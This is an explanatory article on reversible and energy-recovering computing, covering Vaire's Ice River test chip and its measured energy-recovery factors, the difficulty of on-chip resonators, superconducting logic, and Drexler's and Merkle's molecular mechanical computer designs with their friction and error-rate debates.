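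Many of the early projects tried to match ordinary general-purpose processors, where a slow clock is a serious handicap. Rodolfo Rosini, an entrepreneur who started a reversible computing company in 2021, told Kahn that he had expected the large chip makers to have teams working on the subject already. None was actively pursuing it, and one told him that it was "too far down the list". (The industry had not ignored it entirely, since the website of Rosini's company, Vaire, lists a former leader of a reversible computing team at Intel Labs.)

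DeBenedictis, who runs a small computing company, is harsher about the field and says its history may be an "infinite loop" in which each programme gets funding, makes a test chip and reaches the same milestone as the one before. Critics then point to leakage, slow clocks, extra chip area and immature tools, and the next programme accepts these as known risks and starts again. He thinks the field needs a chip that can scale up, and that another small demonstration would not help much.

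### Ice River

Rosini founded Vaire with Hannah Earley, a Cambridge researcher in unconventional computing, and Andrew Sloss, a former Arm engineer. They later recruited Frank. By May 2025 the London company had raised $10 million and employed about 20 people. It plans to use reversible logic in chips like the graphics processors that run AI, which already spread their work over thousands of slower units. Frank and Knight had wanted people to write reversible algorithms, but Earley thinks "no one will ever write reversible computing software from scratch", so Vaire hides the reversibility from programmers by putting the reversible gates inside the chip and keeping its external connections conventional.

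Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator that serves as both clock and power supply. Earley said in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the small team had put most of its effort into the resonator. The team deliberately left the logic simple and unoptimised. It consisted of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line. A contract manufacturer made the chip in a 22-nanometre CMOS process.

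The 50% in Clarke's headline was a prediction. In May 2025 the finished chips were still on their way from the factory, and Vaire had only simulated the resonator. Some reports did not make this clear. For example, BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025) describes a built chip with a resonator that can recycle half its energy, although it repeats the company's warning that the figure excludes significant overheads elsewhere.

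Vaire tested the chip in August 2025. Science News reports that it used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an article in the trade publication EE Times, reports that at 500 MHz the chip had an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 when the resonator drove an array of capacitors and 1.41 when it drove an adder. The summary is careless in places. For example, it dates the announcement to March 2025, two months before Kahn reported that nobody had yet evaluated the chip.

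Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper, defines the factor, R, as

R = energy supplied to the logic in each cycle ÷ energy lost as heat in each cycle.

The chip then recovers a fraction 1 − 1/R of the energy it receives. An ordinary chip loses all of that energy, so its factor R is 1. A chip with a factor of 1.41 loses 1/1.41, or 71%, and recovers 29%, which fits the 30% in Science News.

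| What the resonator drives | Factor | Energy recovered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonator alone, May 2025 | 2 | 50% | simulation |
| Capacitor array | 1.77 | 43.5% | measurement |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% | measurement |

Quantum Zeitgeist misstates what the factor means when it says the chip reclaims 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would dissipate, because a circuit that did this would be a source of energy.

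Vaire presented results from the chip at an industry conference in September 2025. According to the session's announcement, AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025), the session would present findings that "validate energy recovery at the logic level", but the announcement gives no numbers. The white paper contains no measurements from Ice River either, so the public figures come from journalists.

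### What the 29% is a saving from

Vaire's definition compares the energy a circuit loses with the energy supplied to that circuit. A buyer would want to compare the loss with the energy used by the best ordinary circuit for the same job, which may need less to begin with. If the reversible adder moved 41% more charge than an ordinary adder, the whole saving would disappear. This is plausible because adiabatic designs usually have about twice as many transistors.

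Thornton also points out that an ordinary gate uses switching energy only when its output changes, while an energy-recovery circuit charges its wires in every cycle. With random data, an ordinary wire goes from 0 to 1 in only a quarter of the cycles. If the wires are otherwise alike, an energy-recovery circuit therefore needs a recovery factor above 4 to use less energy, and Vaire's adder is far below that.

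It therefore matters which comparison Vaire made, and the two accounts differ. Science News mentions a regular chip performing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist says the resonator was compared with a standard square-wave driver, which suggests that the team drove the same test circuits in two ways. Before the test, Anderson had told Kahn that a result would be significant if the chip beat one with "a standard circuit style and conventional clocking". If Quantum Zeitgeist is right, Ice River has not yet met that condition, although it has shown that charge can return to an on-chip supply and be reused.

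Earley's plans for the next chip also suggest that the first was not yet competitive. She told Clarke that the next one would concentrate on the logic and aim for energy recovery along with competitive performance, power and area. Vaire has also aimed for 1 GHz, double Ice River's speed. By late November 2026 it had announced no second chip on its website. Rosini said in 2024 that Vaire was targeting full-scale production by 2027, but the later company profile in AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* mentions only a path to production "this decade".

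### Why the resonator is the hard part

With the capacitor array, which does no computing, the chip lost 56.5% of the energy supplied. With the adder, it lost 71%. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, roughly four-fifths of the loss in the adder test came from the resonator, its driver and the wires that carry its signal, rather than from the logic.

The resistance of the transistors in the logic should account for little of the loss. In Thornton's model of a 45-nanometre process, a switch has a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a gate input has a capacitance of 1.7 femtofarads, so RC is 17 picoseconds. If the voltage rises over a quarter of a 500 MHz cycle, or 500 picoseconds, the adiabatic formula gives a loss of 3.4% of CV², compared with 50% for abrupt charging. Real circuits lose more because they have longer wires and several switches in a row, but there is still plenty of room for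 improvement.

One difficulty is that a simple resonator, made from an inductor and a capacitor, produces a sine wave, while Vaire's logic needs a trapezoidal wave. In a trapezoidal wave, the voltage rises steadily, stays flat, falls steadily and stays flat again. The flat parts hold one group of gates steady while the next group changes. Vaire acknowledges in its white paper that generating this wave is "non-trivial", especially on the chip itself.

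The signal then has to reach every part of the chip. An ordinary chip distributes its clock through a tree of amplifiers, which restore the signal as it weakens. These amplifiers would waste the energy that the resonator is meant to recover, so Ice River uses plain wiring. As a result, the trapezoidal signal gets weaker and more distorted as it travels. Higher speeds make this worse, which is a problem for Vaire's 1 GHz target.

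DeBenedictis considers the inductor the main obstacle. If an ordinary chip uses 100 watts to charge its wires, a reversible version still needs something like 100 watts to flow in, but it saves energy by recovering most of it. The inductor has to handle the whole flow. Its quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy stored divided by the energy lost in each cycle. Losing only 10% per cycle takes a Q of about 63, and losing 1% takes about 630. Engineers had identified this problem by 1993, when the MIT group was starting to publish its designs.

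A larger coil of thicker wire would help, but a chip has little space for one. A coil's magnetic field also spreads about as far as the coil is wide, so it interferes with nearby coils and data wires.

Vaire has considered a mechanical alternative, a microscopic vibrating part called a MEMS resonator. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025), drawing on IEEE Spectrum, gives its expected energy recovery as 99.97%. That is a recovery factor of about 3,300, which would need a Q of about 21,000. In the same article, Earley spoke of a 4,000-fold improvement over ten to fifteen years. To reach that, Ice River's adder would need a recovery factor about 2,800 times as high. According to DeBenedictis, at least one earlier programme also used a MEMS resonator, so the idea alone has not been enough to produce a commercial chip.

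Independent engineers found Ice River encouraging but had reservations. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University called the result "quite exciting" but warned that the method is slow and that packing chips more densely to compensate raises the cost. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had to recover more energy and scale up.

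### Design tools and better inductors

Thornton's RENESIS, released in August 2026, addresses the lack of design software. It converts the description of an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one, checking after each change that the circuit still computes the same thing. An AI agent wrote most of the code to Thornton's specifications. In a trial on twenty circuits not used in its development, extra optimisation reduced the modelled energy of fifteen of the nineteen that completed it. The median circuit used about 9% less modelled energy than the version the tool produces by default.

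These savings are between two adiabatic designs compared on a computer. Nobody built the circuits, and the comparison does not show how they would perform against ordinary chips. The tool could still shorten the design work considerably. Thornton also found that the established software for reversible circuits, used mostly for quantum computing, is a poor guide here, because a circuit that scores well on its measures can move a lot of charge in CMOS.

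DeBenedictis proposes replacing ordinary coils with kinetic inductors. These are strips of superconductor that store energy mainly in the motion of the charge carriers, so they need little magnetic field and designers can pack them tightly. He calculates that one layer of the material, made with an existing manufacturing process, could store at most about 2.7 nanojoules per square centimetre, so at 1 GHz it could supply and take back about 2.7 watts per square centimetre.

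A single layer of the material measuring 4 by 4 millimetres could handle 425 milliwatts. That is enough for Horse Ridge, a chip of the same size that controls quantum bits at 4 kelvin and dissipates at most 165 milliwatts. Horse Ridge is also a sensible first use because it already has to be cold and its heat is a problem for the quantum computer. One square centimetre of the material could just about handle a 14-watt chip designed for room temperature, if cooling allowed the chip's voltage to drop from 1 volt to 0.4. DeBenedictis calculates that a leading AI processor, which uses about a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers.

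### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

Some researchers would make the logic itself superconducting. The adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) represents a bit by the direction of a current in a small superconducting loop, and a slowly changing supply current switches the bit. The MIT presentation *Zeptojoule Computing* describes AQFP as digital logic near the Landauer limit. Thornton says it has the best open design software of any adiabatic technology.

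The Landauer limit is lower at low temperatures, but the energy used for refrigeration cancels the advantage. At 4 kelvin, the limit is 0.038 zJ per bit. Even a perfect refrigerator uses another 74 times that much energy to move the heat to a room at 300 kelvin, which brings the total to 2.9 zJ, the same as the limit at room temperature.

Suppose that a superconducting memory cell at 4 kelvin gives off five times the Landauer limit for that temperature each time it erases a bit. With a perfect refrigerator, the total would be five times the room-temperature limit, or about 14 zJ. If the refrigerator needed ten times the ideal amount of energy, the total would be about 140 zJ, still about 1/4,600 of Thornton's figure for switching a gate in 28-nanometre CMOS. Cooling therefore uses a lot of energy but would not by itself rule out the technology.

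A complete computer would also need a large cold memory and cables to the outside, which let heat in. The refrigerator has to remove that heat even when the computer is idle, so the arrangement makes most sense for large installations that are always busy. According to the MIT presentation, superconducting logic has "a long history of promises", including early lead-alloy junctions that proved unreliable, and there is still "a big leap from devices to datacenters".

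## Rod logic: a computer made of sliding molecular rods

Adiabatic chips save energy by moving charge gradually. Drexler's rod logic applies the same idea to solid objects. Rods about a nanometre wide slide in a rigid housing, and each rod's position represents a 0 or a 1. Knobs on the rods let one rod block another. Drexler set out the design in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machinery that followed his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). Freitas considered it perhaps the best-characterised mechanical nanocomputer, although nobody had built one.

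Sliding rods compute more slowly than electronics because a push travels through diamond at the speed of sound, about 10 kilometres a second, while an electrical signal can approach the speed of light. Atoms are also much heavier than electrons. Freitas put the fastest mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and thought that electronic parts of a similar size might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But mechanical parts are easier to model than nanoscale electronics, which made them useful for arguing about what is physically possible. If the slow mechanical computer would be good enough, a faster molecular one would only strengthen the case.

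### One gate through a clock cycle

A gate in rod logic, called an interlock, is a place where rods cross at right angles. It takes up about 16 cubic nanometres. A NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, can use two input rods that cross one output rod:

1. All the rods start in their retracted positions, and a knob on each input rod stands in the output rod's path.
2. The clock, a mechanical drive that pushes and pulls the rods in a fixed rhythm, sets the inputs. An input of 1 slides its rod forward and takes the knob out of the way. An input of 0 leaves the knob where it is.
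3. The clock pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both knobs are out of the way, the rod slides. If either is still there, a knob on the output rod runs into it, so the rod stays put and the spring stretches.
4. Later gates use the output rod's position as an input. A rod that has moved counts as 0, and one that has stayed put counts as 1.
5. The clock lets the output rod return, and then retracts the input rods.

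A moved rod means 1 at the input and 0 at the output. This difference doesn't matter, because the designer can choose which position blocks the next rod by changing where the knobs are placed.

The input rods move while nothing is pressing on them, so moving them takes little force. When the output rod later pushes against a knob, it pushes across the input rod's direction of travel and so cannot drive it back. A weak movement can therefore control a stronger one, much as a small voltage controls a large current in a transistor. Without this, signals would fade after a few gates.

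The output rod must also return before the input rods do, so that the energy in its stretched spring goes back to the drive. If an input rod moved its knob away while the spring was still stretched, the output rod would snap forward and that energy would turn into heat. The gate also loses no information, because the inputs are still in place when the output disappears. Larger circuits do the same thing layer by layer, in a retractile cascade.

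Drexler's processor design combines the interlocks into programmable logic arrays, grids of crossing rods that compute several logical functions together. An array needs three successive rod movements to produce its results. Freitas also describes a linkage that computes a single AND, OR or NOT in one movement.

### Why a register releases heat

A register has to hold a bit after the inputs that produced it have gone, so it cannot get rid of the bit by running the same steps backwards. Drexler's register is a mechanical version of the two-well memory that physicists used to test Landauer's principle. A small ball sits at one end of a channel or the other, and a movable barrier keeps it there. As Freitas describes it, storing a new bit takes four steps:

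1. The barrier drops, and the ball wanders freely between the two ends.
2. A rod with a spring pushes the ball to the 0 end. This turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat, or 2.9 zJ at room temperature.
3. To store a 0, the barrier simply rises again. To store a 1, an input rod first pushes the ball to the other end, against the spring, and then the barrier rises.
4. The spring rod withdraws, and the drive recovers any energy that the input rod put into the spring.

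The register releases the same 2.9 zJ whether the new bit is a 0 or a 1, because the loss comes from discarding the old bit. Norton's complaint about the bead experiment applies to this register, since the wasteful step is dropping the barrier and letting the ball wander. If another part of the computer still held a copy of the old bit, the register could use it to return the ball to 0 without that step, but Drexler's register has no such copy.

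### A computer 400 nanometres wide

Drexler's example computer has a million interlocks, 100,000 logic rods, 10,000 registers and a flywheel that stores energy for the drive. It fits into a cube 400 nanometres wide, weighs about 10^-16 kilograms, runs at about 1 GHz and uses about 60 nanowatts. Each interlock takes up 16 cubic nanometres and each register 40, so together they would fill a quarter of the cube, leaving room for the drive, housing and cooling.

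Freitas gives the loss per gate as 0.013 zJ per cycle, about 0.003 kT. If every register erases one bit per cycle at the Landauer limit, the power divides up as follows:

| Source of heat | Number | Energy each per cycle | Power at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 1,000,000 | 0.013 zJ | 13 nW |
| Register erasures | 10,000 | 2.9 zJ | 29 nW |
| Everything else | – | – | about 18 nW |

Erasing bits therefore uses the most power, even though there are a hundred gates for every register. The remaining 18 nanowatts would have to cover the drive, friction in the registers and any other losses. If each gate also erased a bit in every cycle, the gates alone would use 2.9 microwatts, nearly fifty times as much as the whole computer. The low power figure depends on reversible logic as well as small parts.

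The forecasters mostly quoted this computer's efficiency. If it completes one instruction per cycle, then

10^9 instructions per second ÷ (60 × 10^-9 watts) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per second per watt.

Freitas rounds this to 10^10 MIPS per watt, which is 10^16 instructions per second per watt. Each instruction uses about 60,000 zJ, roughly 20,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, because it sets the whole machine in motion.

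Merkle suggested that making the computer more nearly reversible could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. But eliminating every register erasure would reduce the power only from 60 to 31 nanowatts, so the rest of the saving would have to come from the gates and the drive, probably by running them more slowly.

Merkle (1989), in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules*, put the loss in rod logic at about 10^-21 joules (1 zJ) per lock operation at room temperature, with each operation taking 50 picoseconds. That is 77 times the gate figure given a few years later, and slower movement could explain part of the drop. A million gates each losing 1 zJ per operation at 1 GHz would use a microwatt. In the same note, Merkle compared rod logic with a superconducting device that would lose only a thousandth as much at 4 kelvin, but noted that most of the gap would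 disappear if both ran at the same speed and temperature.

One of these computers would be easy to cool. It would give off 60 nanowatts of heat, or about 6 watts per square centimetre of surface, far less than the 100 watts per square centimetre that Frank and Knight assumed for ordinary cooling. A solid block of them would be harder to cool, because each cubic centimetre would produce about a megawatt. Drexler proposed to carry the heat away with a refrigerant flowing through branching pipes at close to the speed of sound.

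The example computer also has very little memory, only 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) at one bit per register. By Freitas's estimates, stacks of register rods could store about 10^7 bits per cubic micron, so a gigabyte would take up 800 cubic microns, more than 12,000 times the volume of the processor. A molecular tape could store the same gigabyte in less than one cubic micron, but it would have to wind to the right place before each read. Counting processors alone therefore overstates how much useful computing would fit into a given space.

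A simpler machine could be much smaller. Freitas sketches one with 2,000 gates and 100 registers, comparable to the Intel 4004, the 1971 microprocessor with 2,300 transistors. Freitas's machine would fit into a cube 33 nanometres wide and could run at a slow 1 kHz.

### Thermal jitter and the error rate

Heat constantly shakes a rod's parts, and if a blocking knob moves far enough out of place, the rod it should stop can slip past. The usual formula for a part held by something springy gives its typical displacement as

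σ = √(kT/s),

where s is the stiffness in newtons per metre. At room temperature, a part held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Larger displacements quickly become rarer. The chance of one as large as x is roughly

e^(−sx²/2kT).

Drexler's rod logic had an error rate of 10^-12, which by this formula means that a part must stray more than seven times its typical displacement to cause an error. The example computer's million gates, working at 1 GHz, perform 10^15 operations per second. If the error rate applies to each gate operation, the computer would make about a thousand errors per second.

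Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, replied that an error rate of 10^-12 was only the design objective and that small changes would reduce it enormously. Making every part twice as big doubles its stiffness, which doubles the exponent in the formula. The error rate then falls from 10^-12 to 10^-24, and the computer would make one error in about thirty years. Merkle expected the rate to be much lower still, because the knobs would also be twice as big. A part would have to stray twice as far to cause an error, and since the formula squares that distance, the exponent would grow another fourfold.

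Cooling the computer to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen would divide kT by almost four and reduce the error rate to about 10^-47 without changing the parts. Merkle also proposed shortening the rods. Drexler's logic element had 16 inputs and 16 outputs along a rod, and its reliability depended on how much the rod stretched between the most distant pair. A rod with fewer inputs and outputs would stretch less, but the computer would need more gates to do the same job.

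Merkle's reply is convincing about errors caused by elastic jitter, which do fall that steeply. But doubling every dimension multiplies the volume by eight, and moving the heavier parts twice as far in the same time takes 32 times the kinetic energy. Critics accept that a mechanical computer will work if its parts are big and slow enough, but they doubt that it would still beat transistors, and the forecasts depended on it doing so by a wide margin.

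Critics have also argued that Drexler calculated how heat makes a rod vibrate internally but left out how it shakes the whole rod along its track, and the mechanism pushing the rod. They rely on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a general result in physics that connects friction with noise. A moving part loses energy to the random motion of the atoms around it, and those same atoms give it random kicks, so more friction means stronger kicks.

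One critic put Drexler's friction figures into this relation and calculated that a rod would typically drift about 0.7 nanometres in a cycle, which is about as far as it can move before the gate fails. But this calculation assumes that the rod can drift freely. In Drexler's design, extra knobs hold the rod against solid stops at the ends of its travel, and those stops could be nearly as stiff as chemical bonds. The critic agreed that a rod would not drift that far if the mechanism worked as described, but still thought Drexler's losses were too close to the limits set by quantum mechanics to be realistic. The critic estimated that the true losses would be at least a hundred to a thousand times as high.

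Norton's thermodynamic objection threatens rod logic less than it first appears to, because a single clock moves the gates together. Norton's minimum for a very reliable step is 190 zJ. If each movement of the clock counts as one step, ten movements per cycle would add only 1,900 zJ to the 60,000 zJ that the computer already uses. If each of a million gates counted as a separate step, they would need about 190 microwatts, some 3,000 times Drexler's figure. The lower figure holds only if the rods follow the clock closely rather than moving into position independently.

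### Friction and sticking

Chemists worried that the knobs would bond when they touched and stay stuck. An exposed carbon atom with an unused bond would react with almost anything, so the standard answer is to cap the surfaces with hydrogen or other atoms that leave no bonds free. Capped surfaces still attract each other weakly when they are very close, and the drive must pull the knobs apart against this attraction. In principle, the machine can recover the energy this takes if it brings the surfaces together and separates them slowly. If they snap together, the machine loses the energy as heat.

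In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle object to the suggestion that designers had overlooked sticking. They point out that in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman proposed running very small bearings without lubricant, and that in 1987 Drexler analysed how a bearing's symmetry affects its static friction. Every surface is bumpy at the atomic scale. If the bumps on two surfaces line up, all the atoms have to climb over one another at once. If the spacings differ, some atoms move uphill while others move downhill, and most of the forces cancel.

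Experiments later gave this idea some support. Hall (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings*, reported that John Cumings and A. Zettl had made a sliding bearing from nested carbon nanotubes. A commentary published with their result in *Science* noted that Drexler had foreseen the technique. But smooth nested tubes are close to the best possible case. Rod logic needs knobs that repeatedly collide, press and separate, which the nanotube experiment did not test.

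The friction is also hard to estimate. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2013) found that published estimates for carbon nanotube bearings differed by as much as eight orders of magnitude. Given so much disagreement about a simple bearing, Drexler's figure of 0.013 zJ for a complete gate is at best provisional.

If the critics are right and the gates lose a thousand times as much energy as Drexler calculated, they would use 13 microwatts at 1 GHz, and each cube would have to shed about 1,400 watts per square centimetre. But if the losses come from drag, the power falls with the square of the speed, as in an adiabatic circuit. Slowing the clock about 32-fold, to roughly 32 MHz, would bring the gates back to 13 nanowatts. Gates and registers together would then use about 4.4 × 10^-16 joules per instruction, or about 2 × 10^15 instructions per joule.

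A thousandfold error in the drag would therefore reduce the computer's speed to a thirtieth and its efficiency to about a seventh. That would weaken claims about how much computing fits into a cubic millimetre more than claims about how little energy it needs. Static friction and snapping surfaces would be more serious problems, because slowing the clock does not eliminate those losses.

### Merkle's designs without sliding contact

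Merkle proposed ways to avoid the collisions altogether. In his 1993 buckling logic, the direction in which a thin rod bends represents the bit. A rod squeezed from both ends eventually bows to one side, and a light push from a neighbouring rod while the pressure is building can determine which. If the pressure builds slowly enough, the rod never snaps into place, and slowly releasing the pressure returns the stored energy. The superconducting AQFP circuits work in much the same way. Freitas mentions a much larger functioning memory cell of this type, a bridge about 10 microns long that stores a bit by buckling into one of two positions.

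*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) presents a design for a computer made of stiff bars and hinges. Every part stays permanently connected to its neighbours, so no knobs collide and no surfaces slide over one another.

The basic unit is a lock made of two parallelograms of hinged bars, one above the other, with a connecting bar between them. Either parallelogram can lean to the right to represent a 1, but only if all its upright bars are parallel and the same length. When the upper one leans, it tilts the connecting bar, which is then no longer parallel to the uprights of the lower one. This prevents the lower parallelogram from moving until the upper one has returned, and vice versa, so the lock can represent 00, 10 or 01, but not 11.

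A second part, the balance, is a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle. Each end connects to a lock. When the clock pushes on the middle, the locked end stays still and the free end moves, so the locks determine which end moves. Each bit uses two bars, one that moves for a 0 and one that moves for a 1. Merkle and colleagues show how to build all the standard two-input gates from locks and balances, along with a reversible Fredkin gate and a memory. A four-part clock passes each bit from cell to cell, and running the clock backwards sends the bits back along the same path.

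Like a rod-logic interlock, the lock lets a small force control a large one. Although real bars bend a little, a light force is enough to keep one parallelogram leaning, and the leaning parallelogram holds back a much stronger push on the other. The clock also keeps some cells locked at any time, so forces cannot build up along a chain of more than two cells. This avoids a problem that earlier mechanical designs, including Babbage's adder, had with large circuits.

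In a molecular version, the bars could be carbon nanotubes and the hinges single chemical bonds. The lock that Merkle's group modelled contains 120,695 atoms and measures 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres. Its volume, about 6,000 cubic nanometres, is nearly 400 times that of Drexler's whole interlock, and a NAND gate needs several locks. A million locks would fill a cube about 1.8 microns wide. The design therefore loses much of the density that had made rod logic attractive to the forecasters.

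In return, it promises extremely low friction. Hogg, Moses and Allis, in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* (2017), simulated a joint that turns on single bonds in a rigid diamond-like housing. They recorded how it fluctuated at 300 kelvin and used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to work out the drag, so here the critics' theorem serves as a measuring tool. The drag coefficient, c, came out at 2 × 10^-35 kg m²/s. Turning such a joint through an angle φ in a time t loses

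c × φ² / t.

For a rotation of one radian in 10 nanoseconds, this gives 2 × 10^-27 joules. Merkle and colleagues use a slightly higher figure, 2.4 × 10^-27 joules per joint at 100 MHz, and estimate that a complete lock would lose about ten times that, or 0.000024 zJ, which is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. At 1 GHz the drag would be ten times as high, but the lock's loss would still be only about a fiftieth of Drexler's figure for a rod-logic gate.

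However, the bars have mass, and the clock has to start and stop them. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) object in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* that earlier mechanical designs have kinetic energies well above kT at practical speeds, and that a machine that doesn't recover this energy loses far more than it saves on friction.

Figures from Merkle's group can be used to check this. The group assumed that half the lock's mass, 9 × 10^-22 kilograms, swings back and forth by 10 nanometres at 100 MHz, reaching 6.3 metres per second. At that speed, its kinetic energy is about 18 zJ, or 4.3 kT. The group used its figures to show that inertia would not break the lock, since the largest force is less than a thousandth of the force needed to break a carbon-carbon bond. It did not calculate how much of the kinetic energy the machine would recover.

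Seet and colleagues cite quality factors of 1,000 to 10,000 for the tiny vibrating arms of atomic force microscopes, in a very good vacuum and at similar frequencies. With a quality factor of 1,000, the lock would lose about 0.6% of its kinetic energy in each cycle, or 0.11 zJ, which is more than 4,000 times the simulated drag in the joints. With a factor of 10,000, the loss would still be more than 400 times the drag, and they expect real gates to have lower quality factors than these purpose-made arms. The total would still be well below the Landauer limit, so the design could remain very efficient, but its efficiency can't be judged from joint friction alone.

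The most striking claim for the design is 10^12 GFLOPS per watt. A GFLOPS is a billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal part) per second, so the claim amounts to 1 zJ per calculation. If joint friction were the only loss, 1 zJ would power about 40,000 lock operations, which is plausibly enough for one calculation. If each lock operation lost 0.11 zJ of kinetic energy, 1 zJ would power only nine. Erasing a single bit would use almost 3 zJ. The claim therefore requires a computer that recovers nearly all its kinetic energy and erases fewer than one bit for every three calculations. Merkle's group acknowledges that the low drag is useful only if the machine avoids other losses and uses reversible gates.

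The group had not built a working system when it published the design. It calculated that existing methods for making microscopic machines, using flexible strips two microns wide instead of hinges, could fit the equivalent of the Intel 4004 onto a chip 2.8 centimetres square. Its members also patented the scheme in the US as *Mechanical computing systems* (2020), and the patent belongs to CBN Nano Technologies.

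Engineers have made working mechanical gates of other designs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* describes gates with flexible joints that a team made by three kinds of 3D printing. The team tested the gates from one method, and they performed as the computer model had predicted. Freitas mentions a reversible mechanical latch, about 50 nanometres in size, that researchers made in 1996 and operated with the tip of an atomic force microscope. The researchers noted its similarity to one of Drexler's gates. Both are evidence that mechanical logic works, but neither was built at the size where heat moves the parts about.

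### Simulations of gates that heat keeps shaking

Seet, Ouldridge and Doye tackled that problem with gates so small that the moving parts have hardly any kinetic energy beyond what heat already gives them. At 2.87 GHz, the highest speed they tested, the excess for a gate and its drivers was at most 0.3 kT. This avoids the losses from starting and stopping heavy parts, but the gate cannot rely on momentum to carry a part into position. At every stage, the parts have to settle where their energy is lowest, with a barrier high enough to stop heat from knocking them into the wrong state.

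They simulated the gates as rigid bodies made of beads, each representing a cluster of atoms. Random forces imitated the effect of heat, and drag was set to match air at room temperature. A rotating external field served as the clock, turning small arms that pushed a clutch into place so that one part could pass its position to another, then pulled the clutch out.

Their NAND gate has a winged piece connected to two inputs and one output. If either input is 0, it pulls the winged piece and the output into the 1 position. If both inputs are 1, they force the output to 0. This design does not depend on straining a spring, as a simpler gate would if it used a spring that only both inputs together could overcome. The four input states of that simpler gate would have quite different energies.

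The team first tested a single memory bit. As the clock slowed, the average work needed to overwrite the bit approached kT ln 2, both at room temperature and at twice that temperature. Running the process backwards recovered nearly the same amount of work and left the bit in a random state. The simulation thus reproduced Landauer's principle in a machine with recognisable moving parts. The work lost in the NAND gate was proportional to the clock speed and so approached zero as the clock slowed, as expected for a reversible gate.

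The gate was also accurate. In 120,000 runs at 1.44 GHz, Seet and colleagues found no errors at room temperature, or at two or four times that temperature. Errors appeared only at six times room temperature, about 1,800 kelvin, where the worst case failed 2.2 times in 10,000 runs. In a harder test that switched the gate from one set of inputs to another, errors appeared at four times room temperature and reached 3.3 in 10,000.

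About a hundred thousand successful runs are too few to confirm an error rate as low as Drexler's 10^-12, but the hot runs allow a rough extrapolation. If errors depend on temperature through a factor of e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier height, then dividing the temperature by six raises the error rate to the sixth power. The first test then implies a rate of about 10^-22 at room temperature, and the switching test about 10^-14. Both would meet Drexler's target, although the calculation assumes that the parts stay equally stiff and fail in the same way at every temperature.

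Connecting the gates proved harder than making one work. A gate's output swings through a smaller angle than its inputs, so the signal weakens. Connecting the output of one gate directly to the input of the next produced too many errors. The team solved this by adding wedge-shaped boosters that push each output the rest of the way and by using several external controls to operate the gates in stages. With these additions, they simulated a working half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits.

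They did not count the energy needed to run the external field, reasoning that one source could drive so many circuits that each circuit's share would be negligible. The losses in Vaire's resonator are a reason for caution about that assumption. The beads also do not represent any particular molecule, and Seet and colleagues say that chemists cannot yet make such gates efficiently.

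## Why no molecular mechanical computer has been built

Drexler's example computer would contain about 5 billion atoms, judging by its weight and assuming it were mostly carbon, and nearly all of them would have to be in the right place. A misplaced knob would make a gate give wrong answers, and a stray reactive atom could bond two rods together. Chemists can make molecules with every atom in the right place, but they consider a molecule of a hundred atoms large and complex, as Drexler noted in his reply to Simson Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990).

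Drexler therefore proposed to build an assembler first, a molecular machine that would make objects by placing atoms or small groups of atoms. It would work by mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a tool holds the reacting molecules and brings them together at a chosen place, instead of leaving them to collide at random in a liquid. A single assembler placing one atom per second would take about 160 years to place 5 billion atoms, so Drexler wanted assemblers that worked quickly and could copy themselves.

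### The smallest useful assembler

Drexler's simplest design has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and takes up a cube about 100 nanometres wide. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would float in a liquid full of feedstock molecules, each with a reactive group at one end and a handle of several dozen atoms at the other. It would build things in four steps:

1. A receptor in the wall grips a feedstock molecule by its handle and rotates, carrying it inside. The interior contains only helium, which does not react with anything there.
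2. A robot arm takes the handle and presses the molecule against others, which turns its end into a highly reactive tool.
3. The arm pushes the tool against the workpiece, adding a group of atoms or pulling one off.
4. A pump expels the used handle.

The operator would control the arm from outside by changing the pressure of the liquid. Different actuators respond at different pressures, so the same pulses could drive any number of assemblers in step.

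Drexler estimated that an assembler could perform about 200 operations per second. If each operation places one atom, it could copy itself in about 28 hours. He allowed one error in 100 million operations, so roughly one copy in five would contain a mistake. A 5-billion-atom computer built at that error rate would contain about 50 mistakes, but he expected mature assemblers to make only one error in 10^15 operations. Freitas and Merkle noticed that Drexler gave no way to detach a new assembler without disturbing the sealed interior of its parent.

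### Drexler's route through softer machines

Nobody can build this assembler directly, because making its parts would take an assembler. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked backwards, looking for a simpler machine that could build the assembler, then a still simpler one that could build that machine, until he reached something that could be made with existing chemistry. The book's last chapter describes these stages and two ways to begin.

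| Stage | Drexler's description | What it had to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Brownian assembly of medium-scale blocks | Proteins or similar molecules that drift together in a liquid and lock into larger structures |
| 1b | Mechanosynthetic assembly of small building blocks | A microscope probe that puts small molecules in chosen places |
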